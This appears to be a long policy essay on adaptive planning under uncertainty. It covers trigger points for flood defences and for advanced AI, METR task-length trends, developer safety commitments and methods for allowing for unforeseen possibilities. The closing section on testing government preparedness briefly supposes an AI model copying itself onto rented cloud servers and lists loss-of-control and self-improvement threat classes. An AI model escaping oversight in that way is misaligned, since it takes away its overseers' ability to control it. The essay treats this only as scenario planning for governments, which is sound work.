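The Maeslant barrier, a pair of floating gates, has protected Rotterdam from storm surges since 1997. A computer closes the gates when it forecasts water 3 metres above the Dutch reference level in the city, a level the engineers expected about once in ten years. They also allowed for 50 cm of sea-level rise. As the sea rises, weaker storms can push the water to 3 metres, so the gates have to close more often and delay more ships.

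The limit of 50 cm is a condition, not a date. At the recent rate off the Dutch coast, about 3 mm a year, the sea would take 167 years to rise that far. At 10 mm a year it would take 50. In 2023 the Dutch meteorological institute published scenarios in which the sea rises by anything from 26 to 124 cm by 2100, so the barrier could reach its limit well before then or not in this century. A simplified map of the possible switches looks like this:

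| Action | Stops working when | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present barrier | The sea has risen about 50 cm | Any of the actions below |
| Modify the barrier and raise the dikes behind it | The sea reaches the new limit, or the city has no room for higher dikes | A new barrier, or locks |
| Build a new barrier that normally stays open | It closes so often that the port suffers | Locks |
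| Close the river mouth with permanent locks | Pumps and other channels cannot carry the river water to the sea | Very little, since reopening the river would require much higher dikes |

The locks are at the end of every route. Building them first would protect the city but use up the other options.

Switching plans takes time, so the trigger has to come before the limit. Suppose the limit is a 50 cm rise in sea level, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. At 3 mm a year, the sea rises 9 cm in that time, so work must begin when the rise reaches 41 cm. At 10 mm a year, it rises 30 cm, so work must begin at 20 cm. Planners therefore need to track the rate of rise as a second signpost, along with the height of the sea.

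### Paying to keep options open

In 2008 a Dutch government committee recommended raising the IJsselmeer, a lake of about 1,100 square kilometres, by up to 1.5 metres. Surplus river water drains from the lake into the sea at low tide, and a higher lake could keep draining by gravity after 2100 even if the sea rose. The government later decided to keep the lake's average winter level unchanged until at least 2050 and to install pumps in the dam between the lake and the sea. It left open the option of raising the winter level by up to 30 cm after 2050.

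If the sea rises slowly, the country will have avoided rebuilding its lake shores needlessly. But it has to buy and run the pumps, and anyone building beside the lake would be wise to allow for higher water that may never come.

An invented example shows when such flexibility is worth its price. A town can build a high dike now for €100 million or a low one for €60 million. If the sea later rises a lot, the town will have to replace the low dike with a high one, for another €100 million. A third design, a low dike on foundations wide enough for a high one, costs €70 million now and €50 million to raise later. If *p* is the probability that the town will need the high dike, the expected costs in millions of euros are:

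- High dike: 100
- Low dike: 60 + 100*p*
- Low dike on wide foundations: 70 + 50*p*

The wide foundations are the cheapest choice when *p* is between 20% and 60%. Below that range, the town would probably be paying for foundations it never uses, and above it, building the high dike at once would be cheaper. Counting interest would favour the designs that postpone spending. The AI office's reserve also has a drawback, because the £20 million isn't being spent on retraining while it sits in the bank.

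### Acting early when something doubles

The sea rises by a few millimetres a year, but some measures of AI ability have doubled every few months. Suppose a quantity doubles every *d* months and a response takes *L* months to complete. If the quantity is at level *T* when the response begins, it will have reached *T* × 2^(L/d) when the response is ready. To be ready no later than the danger level *D*, the planner must set the trigger at

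T = D / 2^(L/d)

If a risk indicator doubles every six months and the response takes 12 months, the indicator will quadruple during the response, so the response must begin by the time the indicator reaches a quarter of the danger level.

The best-known measure of this kind, from the evaluators at METR, is the length of software task that an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. GO-Science reports that it rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a factor of 180. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months. At that rate, a response that takes 12 months would have to begin when the measure is at about one fifteenth of the danger level.

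That fraction depends heavily on the starting date. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the same 4 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Both dates can be right if the best systems improved little in between, but the earlier one gives a much longer doubling time. METR (2026) fits a trend to many models instead of relying on two points, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports the fit as of October.

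| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Where a 12-month response must begin |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science's two figures | 3.1 months | 1/15 of the danger level |
| The same figures, starting in March 2023 | 4.7 months | 1/6 |
| METR's fit to models since 2023, as of October 2026 | 129 days | 1/7 |
| METR's fit to its whole record since 2019, as of January 2026 | 196.5 days | Between 1/3 and 1/4 |

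One seventh is a better guide than one fifteenth because it draws on every measured model since 2023. METR's range for that doubling time, 104 to 158 days, gives a range from one eleventh to one fifth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027. A government that would suffer badly from being late should plan for the fast end of the range.

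A trigger based on an outdated doubling time comes too late. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for European decision-makers, links signals such as coding scores to three possible speeds of AI progress. It also sorts 33 measures into those worth taking at any speed and those that depend on the speed. In August 2026 the guide still used a doubling time of seven months for task length, which would put the trigger for a 12-month response at almost a third of the danger level. It lists "rapid intervention mechanisms" only for the fastest progress, but a government that waited for proof of such progress before building them would have very little time left.

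### RAND's first trigger and the problem of false alarms

Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far off. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

If the first trigger is set at two working weeks, or 80 hours, reaching it may be a good time to revise a forecast, but it would be too late to begin a year of preparation for AI that can do projects of that length. The preparation would have to start at about 11 hours based on METR's recent fit, or about 5 hours based on GO-Science's figures. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, was already at about 12 hours.

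However, the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's range ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. At one doubling every 129 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 16 months. A trigger set at 11 hours would have gone off too soon if the true figure was 5 hours, and if it was 66, the model would already have been close to 80 hours.

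The measure may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. GO-Science cautions that it covers particular tasks at less than full reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data about work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts.

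False alarms cost money and make people less willing to act on the next warning. One way to reduce them is to shorten the time needed to respond. If the office spent a little now on draft contracts and a list of qualified staff, it might cut a 12-month response to six months. It could then wait until task length reached 37% of the danger level, or about 30 hours, before spending the rest. But the office would have no dependable way of telling when AI had reached that length, because METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks and has published no figure for several newer models.

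Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one. Suppose each of three signposts has a 20% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, and their errors are independent. Acting only when at least two give a warning cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 10% and raises the chance of detection to about 90%. The benefit shrinks if all three depend on similar tests, because they will tend to be wrong together. For software work, the office might combine a benchmark with records of real projects and interviews with engineers.

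### RAND's second trigger and hidden indicators

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is not directly comparable to the 50% in RAND's second trigger, because it covers one company at the front of the field and the trigger concerns AI research in general. Claude also led the work under human supervision, which may not count as substantial automation, and Anthropic calculated the share using ratings from its own models.

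The doubling formula is also unsuitable for a percentage. Doubling 26% twice gives 104%, so growth has to slow at some point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) On that projection, the company could pass 50% less than a year after the August figure, so a government that needs a year to respond should not wait for that threshold.

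Research can accelerate a great deal before AI leads 50% of it, so the share that AI leads does not measure the speed of research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a speed-up of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised the evaluators. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but staff told them that AI was mainly helping people rather than working alone.

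An acceleration also requires a lower first trigger. If task length began to double twice as often, a 12-month response would have to begin at about one fiftieth of the danger level instead of one seventh. METR's finding comes from a different measure, so it does not show that task length is doubling faster. But planners should recalculate their triggers whenever the rate changes.

Outsiders can see little of this evidence. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but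 it applies to publication, not to a confidential briefing for a government.

Any delay in learning about a model adds to the response time. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. If a government needed 12 months to respond and learned of such a model only when it was released four months later, its total response time would be 16 months. With a doubling time of 129 days, it would have to set its trigger at about one fourteenth of the danger level.

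### Promises by AI developers

Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take specific precautions if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's first policy of this kind, in 2023, committed the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safety procedures.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company will no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling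 Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The policy mainly consists of a safety roadmap, risk reports every three to six months, and points at which senior leaders can veto big advances.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, since its pause would not remove a danger a rival had already created. But if every company adopted the same exception, the first to release a dangerous model would free all the others from their promises. This is a good reason to put such triggers into law, which can bind every company.

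Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now asks for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for it, along with steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, one of these steps is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

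METR says measuring a model's task length typically takes at least one to two weeks. A 14-day wait could therefore end just as the result arrived, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave at least six weeks to act on it. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to the 14 days, and that safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides which research counts.

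*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a different kind of commitment, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would not need to start responding at a small fraction of the danger level, because they would hold back further progress until the response was ready. This works only if every leading company stops at the limit.

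Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. But the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, does not affect this number, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

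### Who decides that a trigger has gone off

People with the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings and promised that the company would publish its own account of its position. A commitment is stronger if it specifies beforehand who will serve as an independent judge and what happens while the parties disagree.

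Crossing a threshold may not change policy, even when nobody disputes that it was crossed. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. They therefore advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to organise a continuing assessment.

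The same history could support the opposite advice, because governments had not committed to a response when any of those milestones was passed. Automatic triggers work well for the Maeslant barrier, whose computer closed the gates during a storm in December 2023 without waiting for a human decision. They work there because engineers can measure water levels accurately, closing the gates for a few hours does little harm compared with a flood, and operators can reopen them afterwards.

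Measures of AI ability are much less reliable, and a long halt to training would be expensive, so an automatic halt is harder to justify. The office can still make smaller steps automatic. When two of its three signposts give a warning, it could release £5 million of its reserve, unless the director publishes a reason not to, and meet within 30 days to decide about the other £15 million. This leaves room for judgement but makes the warning harder to ignore.

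### When a warning would come too late

Adaptive plans depend on planners seeing warning signs early enough to act. The doubling formula assumes smooth growth, but task length can jump with a single release. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated task length was about twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. With jumps that large, a model just below the trigger may be followed by one well above it. Planners can allow for this by halving the trigger again, but no trigger will help if a single training run takes AI from apparently harmless to dangerous.

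Some events also cannot be corrected after they happen. If thieves copy an AI model's files, its developer cannot get every copy back, and the same is true if an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous after release. The first clear sign of a theft may be that somebody is already using the stolen model. Planners should put protection against such events into the first stage of the plan, at step 5, and accept that some of the spending may turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic did something like this in late 2026, when it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its model files.

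## Allowing for possibilities nobody has thought of

Planners can choose signposts only for dangers that somebody has imagined. They may miss a possibility because they forgot it or because nobody has the concept yet. A government that plans a five-year budget without considering a recession has forgotten something familiar, whereas physicists in 1850 left electrons out of their theories because nobody had yet conceived of them.

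Many cases fall in between. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In a simplified version of the story by Steele and Stefánsson, a conservationist compares releasing the moth with digging up the cactus by hand, and asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus. The conservationist knows what a pest is but does not consider that the moth might become one. In reality, the moth destroyed the cactus and the release turned out well, but some other attempts to control Australian pests with imported species did not.

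Methods that remind planners of possibilities they forgot to list may not help them list ones they could not conceive of. A checklist, an outsider or another week of thought might bring a recession to mind. These aids would probably not have helped a planner in the late 1960s, when computers were the size of small houses, to list what people would do with pocket-sized computers.

### A fifth future for the AI office

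A single forgotten future can change which strategy looks best. The director of the AI office compared strategies A, B and C in four futures, all of them about AI. Suppose a colleague points out that a financial crisis could happen, and that the Treasury would then take back unspent money and close any programme not yet running at full size. C would lose its reserve and both its half-sized programmes. A would keep its large retraining programme just when many people needed new jobs. B would keep its testing programme, which would be less useful in a recession.

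| Strategy | Slow | Steady | Fast and safe | Fast and unsafe | Financial crisis | Largest regret before | Largest regret now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 55 | 5 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

C ranked first under minimax regret when there were four futures. Adding the crisis moves it to last, because it scores 50 points less than A there, and A becomes the choice.

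B still has the highest worst score (40) and A still has the highest average (62), but a different fifth future could have changed those results too. If B had scored 10 in the crisis, for example, C would have had the highest worst score, at 20.

The director may be able to fix C. If a law protecting the reserve raised C's score in the crisis to 35, its largest regret would also be 35, and the director would choose C again. But nobody would think of passing that law until somebody mentioned the crisis.

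### How well people notice a gap in a list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree when parts of it are missing. A fault tree is a chart that sorts the possible causes of a failure into categories. Theirs showed why a car might not start. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by this problem and estimate how many of the delays each category would cause.

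One group saw a chart with six named categories and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw charts with three of the six missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Cause of the delay | Full chart (93 students) | First short chart (29 students) | Second short chart (26 students) |
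|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Missing |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Missing | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Missing |
| Ignition | 14.4% | Missing | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Missing | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row adds the full-chart group's estimates for the missing categories to its estimate for other problems. Students who saw the first short chart should therefore have put about 47% under other problems, but they put only 14%. They gave most of the difference to the categories they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw short charts also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

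The team repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full chart put 6% under other problems. The 16 who saw the first short chart put 21.5% there, when they should have put 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. But the figures suggest that experience helped somewhat, since the mechanics made about two-fifths of the necessary adjustment and the students with the same chart made about one-sixth. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

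These experiments compare people's estimates with one another, not with records of real breakdowns. Participants may also have assumed that whoever drew the chart had included the main causes. That would be a sensible assumption about a repair manual, but readers of a government's risk register may well assume the same thing when it is less justified.

### Giving a probability to everything else

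Planners can add a category for everything they have left out, which philosophers call a catch-all. Some philosophers object that nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of a category without knowing what is in it. De Canson (2024) disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it contains a novel or poems. If the recipient knows that the giver loves experimental literature, they can judge that the book is quite likely to be something else without knowing what.

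De Canson adds that named possibilities can be as hard to assess. Someone with no training in physics may know the names of two rival theories but understand neither any better than "some other theory".

Past failures can also help estimate the chance of failure from causes nobody has listed. In 1980, Slovic and colleagues put the share of new dams that failed when their reservoirs first filled at about one in 300. Suppose an engineer lists every cause of failure they can think of for a new dam, and the probabilities add up to one in 1,000. If the dam is typical, the chance of failure from everything else is about one in 430, more than twice the chance from the listed causes.

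Planners rarely have records of hundreds of similar cases, but they can ask how often their earlier lists of possibilities turned out to be incomplete. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that under standard logical definitions of belief and awareness, people cannot believe that there are possibilities they are unaware of. Grant and Quiggin argue that people can still have good reason to expect such possibilities, because they have been surprised before and can see that others overlook things. Steele and Stefánsson would expect a list to have more gaps when the situation is new or complicated.

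They also discuss a rule for people who expect to think of new possibilities later. In their example, someone planning a trip to the beach gives sunshine a 40% chance, cloud 40%, and some other weather 20%. When the person later thinks of mist, the possibility they had missed, they might raise or lower the 20%. But according to the rule, they should not expect in advance to move it in a particular direction, because anyone who expects to raise an estimate should raise it now.

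Suppose health officials investigating a pneumonia outbreak list the possible causes they can think of and give a 5% chance to all others combined. If the cause was missing from their first list in four of the last 20 outbreaks, 20% would be a better starting point. The fault-tree experiments suggest that most people's first estimate of this chance will be too low.

### When a new possibility changes the old odds

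Suppose the officials considered only flu, at 75%, and a SARS-like virus, at 25%, and a scientist then suggests a fungus. The economists Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, build on a rule from their earlier work for revising the old estimates, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Bayesianism is the view that people should give a probability to everything they consider and revise these probabilities by a standard rule as evidence comes in. When evidence rules out one possibility, the standard rule keeps the relative odds of the others the same. Reverse Bayesianism does the same when a possibility joins the list. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, P is a probability before the addition and P⁺ is the probability afterwards, then

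P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Flu was three times as likely as a SARS-like virus, and that ratio should stay the same. If the officials give the fungus 20%, they should divide the remaining 80% into 60% for flu and 20% for the SARS-like virus. If they had started with a catch-all category, they could have taken the fungus's share from it and left the other estimates alone.

| Possible cause | No catch-all: before | No catch-all: after | Catch-all: before | Catch-all: after |
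|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 75% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| SARS-like virus | 25% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fungus | Not considered | 20% | Not considered | 15% |
| Everything else | Not considered | Not considered | 20% | 5% |

The catch-all does not have to shrink after a discovery because, as Karni and Vierø point out, a discovery can also make people think they know less than they had supposed. Each region that explorers mapped left fewer blank ones to fill, but the discovery of DNA's structure raised many new questions. If the fungus surprised the officials, they might reasonably keep "everything else" at 20% and lower the other figures.

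Reverse Bayesianism can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the officials had favoured flu because many patients had no known contact with one another, and they thought that only flu spread silently. A colleague then suggests that a SARS-like virus might spread silently too. The lack of contacts is now much weaker evidence for flu, so the odds should move towards the SARS-like virus, perhaps from three to one in favour of flu to even, although the officials have no new data.

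Steele and Stefánsson use similar counterexamples. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you, and you now think it more likely that they are just good friends. In another, physicists learn of Einstein's special theory of relativity and change their relative confidence in two older ideas, that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion and that it does not.

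They conclude that the old odds should stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on them, but that no rule covers every case. Officials who add a threat to a risk register should therefore check whether it changes their reasons for the other estimates, instead of just scaling them all down.

De Canson also disagrees with Steele and Stefánsson about whether ordinary Bayesianism needs changing. De Canson says it does not, because a complete set of possibilities includes a catch-all from the start, and a person who thinks of something new has learned to make a finer distinction within that set. Steele and Stefánsson object that people who have never suspected a gap do not have such a category in mind, and that nobody can conceive of all the other ways the world might be. They use a narrower catch-all for whatever people suspect they have missed. A planner who already suspects a gap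 can use a catch-all on either view, so the dispute has little effect on a practical decision.

### Choosing between options with undescribed outcomes

To use a catch-all in a decision, a planner also needs some idea of how good or bad the possibilities it covers might be. Karni and Vierø give the example of two medicines, one in use for some time and the other newly approved and apparently more effective. Each may succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has described, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. This gives nine combinations, only four of which can be fully described in advance.

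Karni and Vierø add a value for the unknown outcome to the usual calculation of expected value. This value is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who finds it exciting. A fearful patient might reject a new medicine even though it did better in tests than the old one. Steele and Stefánsson think evidence should matter as well as feelings. A policymaker can ask, for example, whether the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were mostly harmful.

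One example is a form of solar geoengineering that would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker might prefer geoengineering in every outcome they have listed and still sensibly reject it because of outcomes they haven't listed. For example, suppose geoengineering is 10 points better than doing without it in every listed outcome, and there is a 90% chance that the list contains what will happen. The listed outcomes contribute 9 points in its favour. If it would be more than 90 points worse on average in the unlisted outcomes, the policymaker should reject it.

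The director of the AI office can do a similar calculation. In the original four futures, A has an average score of 60 and C has 57.5. If those futures are equally likely and together have an 80% chance, C is the better choice only if it beats A by more than 10 points on average in the unlisted futures. If they have only a 50% chance together, C needs to beat A by more than 2.5 points. The director can then ask whether a reserve would be worth that much in unlisted emergencies. It might be worth a lot in an emergency that required quick spending, but very little in the financial crisis.

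### Reserves and general-purpose capacity

A reserve of money is useful against unforeseen dangers because it can be spent on any of them. But it helps only if the office can keep the money until an emergency comes and can then buy what it needs. For example, an office with £20 million could not assemble an experienced testing team within a week. Planners may therefore need to keep people and equipment in reserve as well as money.

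General-purpose capacity means people, equipment and procedures that are useful in many kinds of emergency. It is usually less effective against an expected danger than something designed for that danger. Suppose specialised laboratories score 80 in emergencies on a government's list and 10 in any other, while general laboratories score 65 and 50. The general laboratories have the higher expected score if the chance that an emergency is not on the list is above about 27%.

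In this case, the mistake in the fault-tree experiment would lead planners to buy the wrong laboratories. If they gave 14% to everything else, as students with the first short chart did, they would buy the specialised laboratories, whereas they would have bought the general ones if they had used 47%.

Several safeguards can also share a weakness that nobody has noticed. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama that damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The designers meant the systems to be independent, but the control cables ran too close together. An AI office that kept three emergency teams might have the same problem if all three relied on one cloud computing provider. Planners can look for such weaknesses by asking what each safeguard depends on, without having to guess what will go wrong.

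### Small steps and a way back

Trying something on a small scale can reveal a danger while it is still possible to stop. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, consider when people should take such precautions. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should guard against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. Grant and Quiggin argue that if most surprises are bad, a calculation based only on known risks will make poorly understood projects look better than they are.

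Under the strict version of the rule, planners must avoid anything that could bring a bad surprise if a secure alternative is available. This is often too cautious, and would even rule out studying the danger, because the study might lead planners to abandon the project and so waste the cost of the study. The looser version allows a project if planners can add a fallback that limits the loss.

An invented example, based on the moth, shows the difference. Releasing an insect to control a weed seems likely to bring a benefit of £10 million, but if there is an unlisted danger, the release will instead cause a loss of £100 million. A trial in an enclosed field costs £2 million and would reveal the danger. If *q* is the chance that the danger exists, the expected results in millions of pounds are:

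- Release at once: 10 − 110*q*
- Trial first, then release if it finds no danger: 8 − 10*q*
- Leave the weed alone: 0

The trial is the best option if *q* is between 2% and 80%, so planners can choose it without a precise estimate. Below that range, releasing the insect at once is best, and above it, leaving the weed alone is best. The strict rule would forbid the trial because it might lose £2 million. Grant and Quiggin show that the looser rule does better than the strict one when a bad surprise is less likely than not and the fallback is cheap enough compared with the expected benefit.

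A trial can reveal only effects that appear while it is running and that its designers chose to measure. Farmers and governments were using the insecticide DDT on a large scale before scientists had considered its side effects. A short trial that measured only how many insects DDT killed would not have detected them.

The rule also requires a secure alternative, which planners sometimes don't have. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong forms of the precautionary principle for forbidding every option, including doing nothing, since each carries some risk. In the insect example, leaving the weed alone is secure because people already know what the weed does. The AI office has no secure alternative, because companies will continue to develop AI whether or not the office acts.

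### Looking for what the team has missed

A team of people with different backgrounds is more likely to think of an overlooked possibility. Suppose each of five people has a 30% chance of thinking of a particular danger. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 83%. If they all have the same training and would notice or miss the same things, the chance stays at 30%.

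The two short fault trees are an extreme example, because each left out the three categories that the other included. Two students from different groups could have reconstructed the full list by comparing charts, while two from the same group would have found only the same three categories on both.

Planners can also imagine that the plan has already failed and ask everyone to explain why. People who are asked whether a plan might fail can quickly say no, but here they have to look for causes. The fault-tree results suggest that people should write down their explanations before they see the official list of risks or hear one another's answers, so that existing categories don't limit their thinking.

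The exercise can make unlikely dangers seem more probable, because people tend to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine it. Slovic and colleagues warn that just discussing a remote hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Biologists who publicly raised hypothetical dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s soon regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. A team should therefore collect explanations first and judge their plausibility later, preferably on another day.

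Methods such as assembling a varied team and asking it to explain an imaginary failure will not reliably uncover something for which nobody has a concept. Such a team in 1850 would not have thought of electrons.

### Whether robust strategies also cope with the unknown

Planners would need special safeguards less if strategies that did well in known futures also tended to do well in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this as a possible argument for robust satisficing, but they are not sure they endorse it. They also found no clear evidence that researchers on deep uncertainty use unawareness to justify robust satisficing. Those researchers do try to reduce unawareness, for example by encouraging participants to propose new strategies.

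The argument depends on how a strategy achieves its robustness. Suppose every emergency requires two of eight resources, such as laboratories, transport and shelter. There are then 28 possible kinds of emergency, one for each pair of resources, and planners have listed four of them. A general plan provides six of the eight resources, which is enough for 15 of the 28 kinds. A specialised plan consists of four procedures, each of which works only in the listed emergency it was written for.

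| Plan | Listed emergencies handled | Unlisted emergencies handled |
|---|---|---|
| General | 3 of 4 | 12 of 24 |
| Specialised | 4 of 4 | 0 of 24 |

The specialised plan is more robust across the known emergencies but useless in the others, so a planner who chose it for its perfect record would make a serious mistake.

The argument works better for comparing one general plan with another. A plan that provided seven resources would handle 21 of the 28 emergencies, compared with 15 for six resources and 10 for five. If the listed emergencies are reasonably typical, a general plan that handles more of them will probably handle more of the unlisted ones too. This assumes that unlisted emergencies require much the same resources as listed ones. That is plausible for many disasters, since a government will usually need to communicate with the public and move supplies whatever has happened.

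The argument fails when all the known futures share an assumption that turns out to be false. C looked robust in four futures because the office could keep its reserve in all of them.

A strategy that is robust across the listed outcomes can also fail because it creates a new danger. Dams and levees protect a floodplain against ordinary floods, but they also encourage people to build there. Slovic and colleagues report that floods became rarer but so much more destructive that average yearly losses rose. Solar geoengineering could have a similar problem. It might do better than the alternative in every listed outcome, making it as robust as possible by that test, but because it is new, there is good reason to expect unlisted outcomes.

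Planners can partly test whether a strategy will hold up in futures nobody has thought of by hiding some futures from the people who design it. They could hide a whole class of futures or ask a separate team to supply some. Setting aside 200 of 1,000 computed futures at random would not be enough, because the same model produced all of them. If the strategy does much worse in the hidden futures than in the ones its designers used, they have probably tailored it to their own list.

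The results will still tend to be too favourable, because somebody has to think of the hidden futures. But the test could have caught the weakness in C if the second team had included a single economist who worried about recessions.

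## Testing governments' preparations for advanced AI

Governments already check their general emergency preparations against lists of scenarios. In 2026, for example, the British government assessed 23 capabilities for responding to crises and, for the first time, had people look for flaws in the results. Mengesha and colleagues tried a similar approach on AI in an August 2026 pilot.

They argue that officials can work out what they would have to do in a crisis more easily than how likely the crisis is. For example, without estimating any probabilities, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally order the cloud company to switch the machines off.

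### Scenarios, capabilities and scores

The team chose four classes of threat and varied three two-way factors within each.

| Threat class | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many actors have the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not begun improving itself |
| Power concentration | Intended or unintended outcome | The actor has or lacks authority | AI acts alone or needs human approval |
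| AI and biology | Intended or unintended outcome | The actor has or lacks authority | Few or many actors have the AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended outcome | Few or many actors have the AI | AI acts alone or needs human approval |

Eight scenarios per class would make 32 in all, but the team's library has 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another. At least three combinations therefore have no scenario.

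The speed of a crisis is not one of the factors, although a government has far longer to organise itself in a crisis that develops over months than in one that is over in an hour. The team judged for each scenario whether the government could act in time, but the design does not ensure a balance of fast and slow crises.

Each response capability pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off (the action) an AI system already in use (the target). The full list has 65. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions:

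- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government do it in time without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

If the scenario creates a need, the rater also scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. For side effects, 1 means that the action requires only money and effort, and 3 means that it causes severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years or affects people whom the threat hardly endangered.

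These scores depend on when the action happens, since a shutdown that works on the first day may be useless a week later. Raters therefore look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target.

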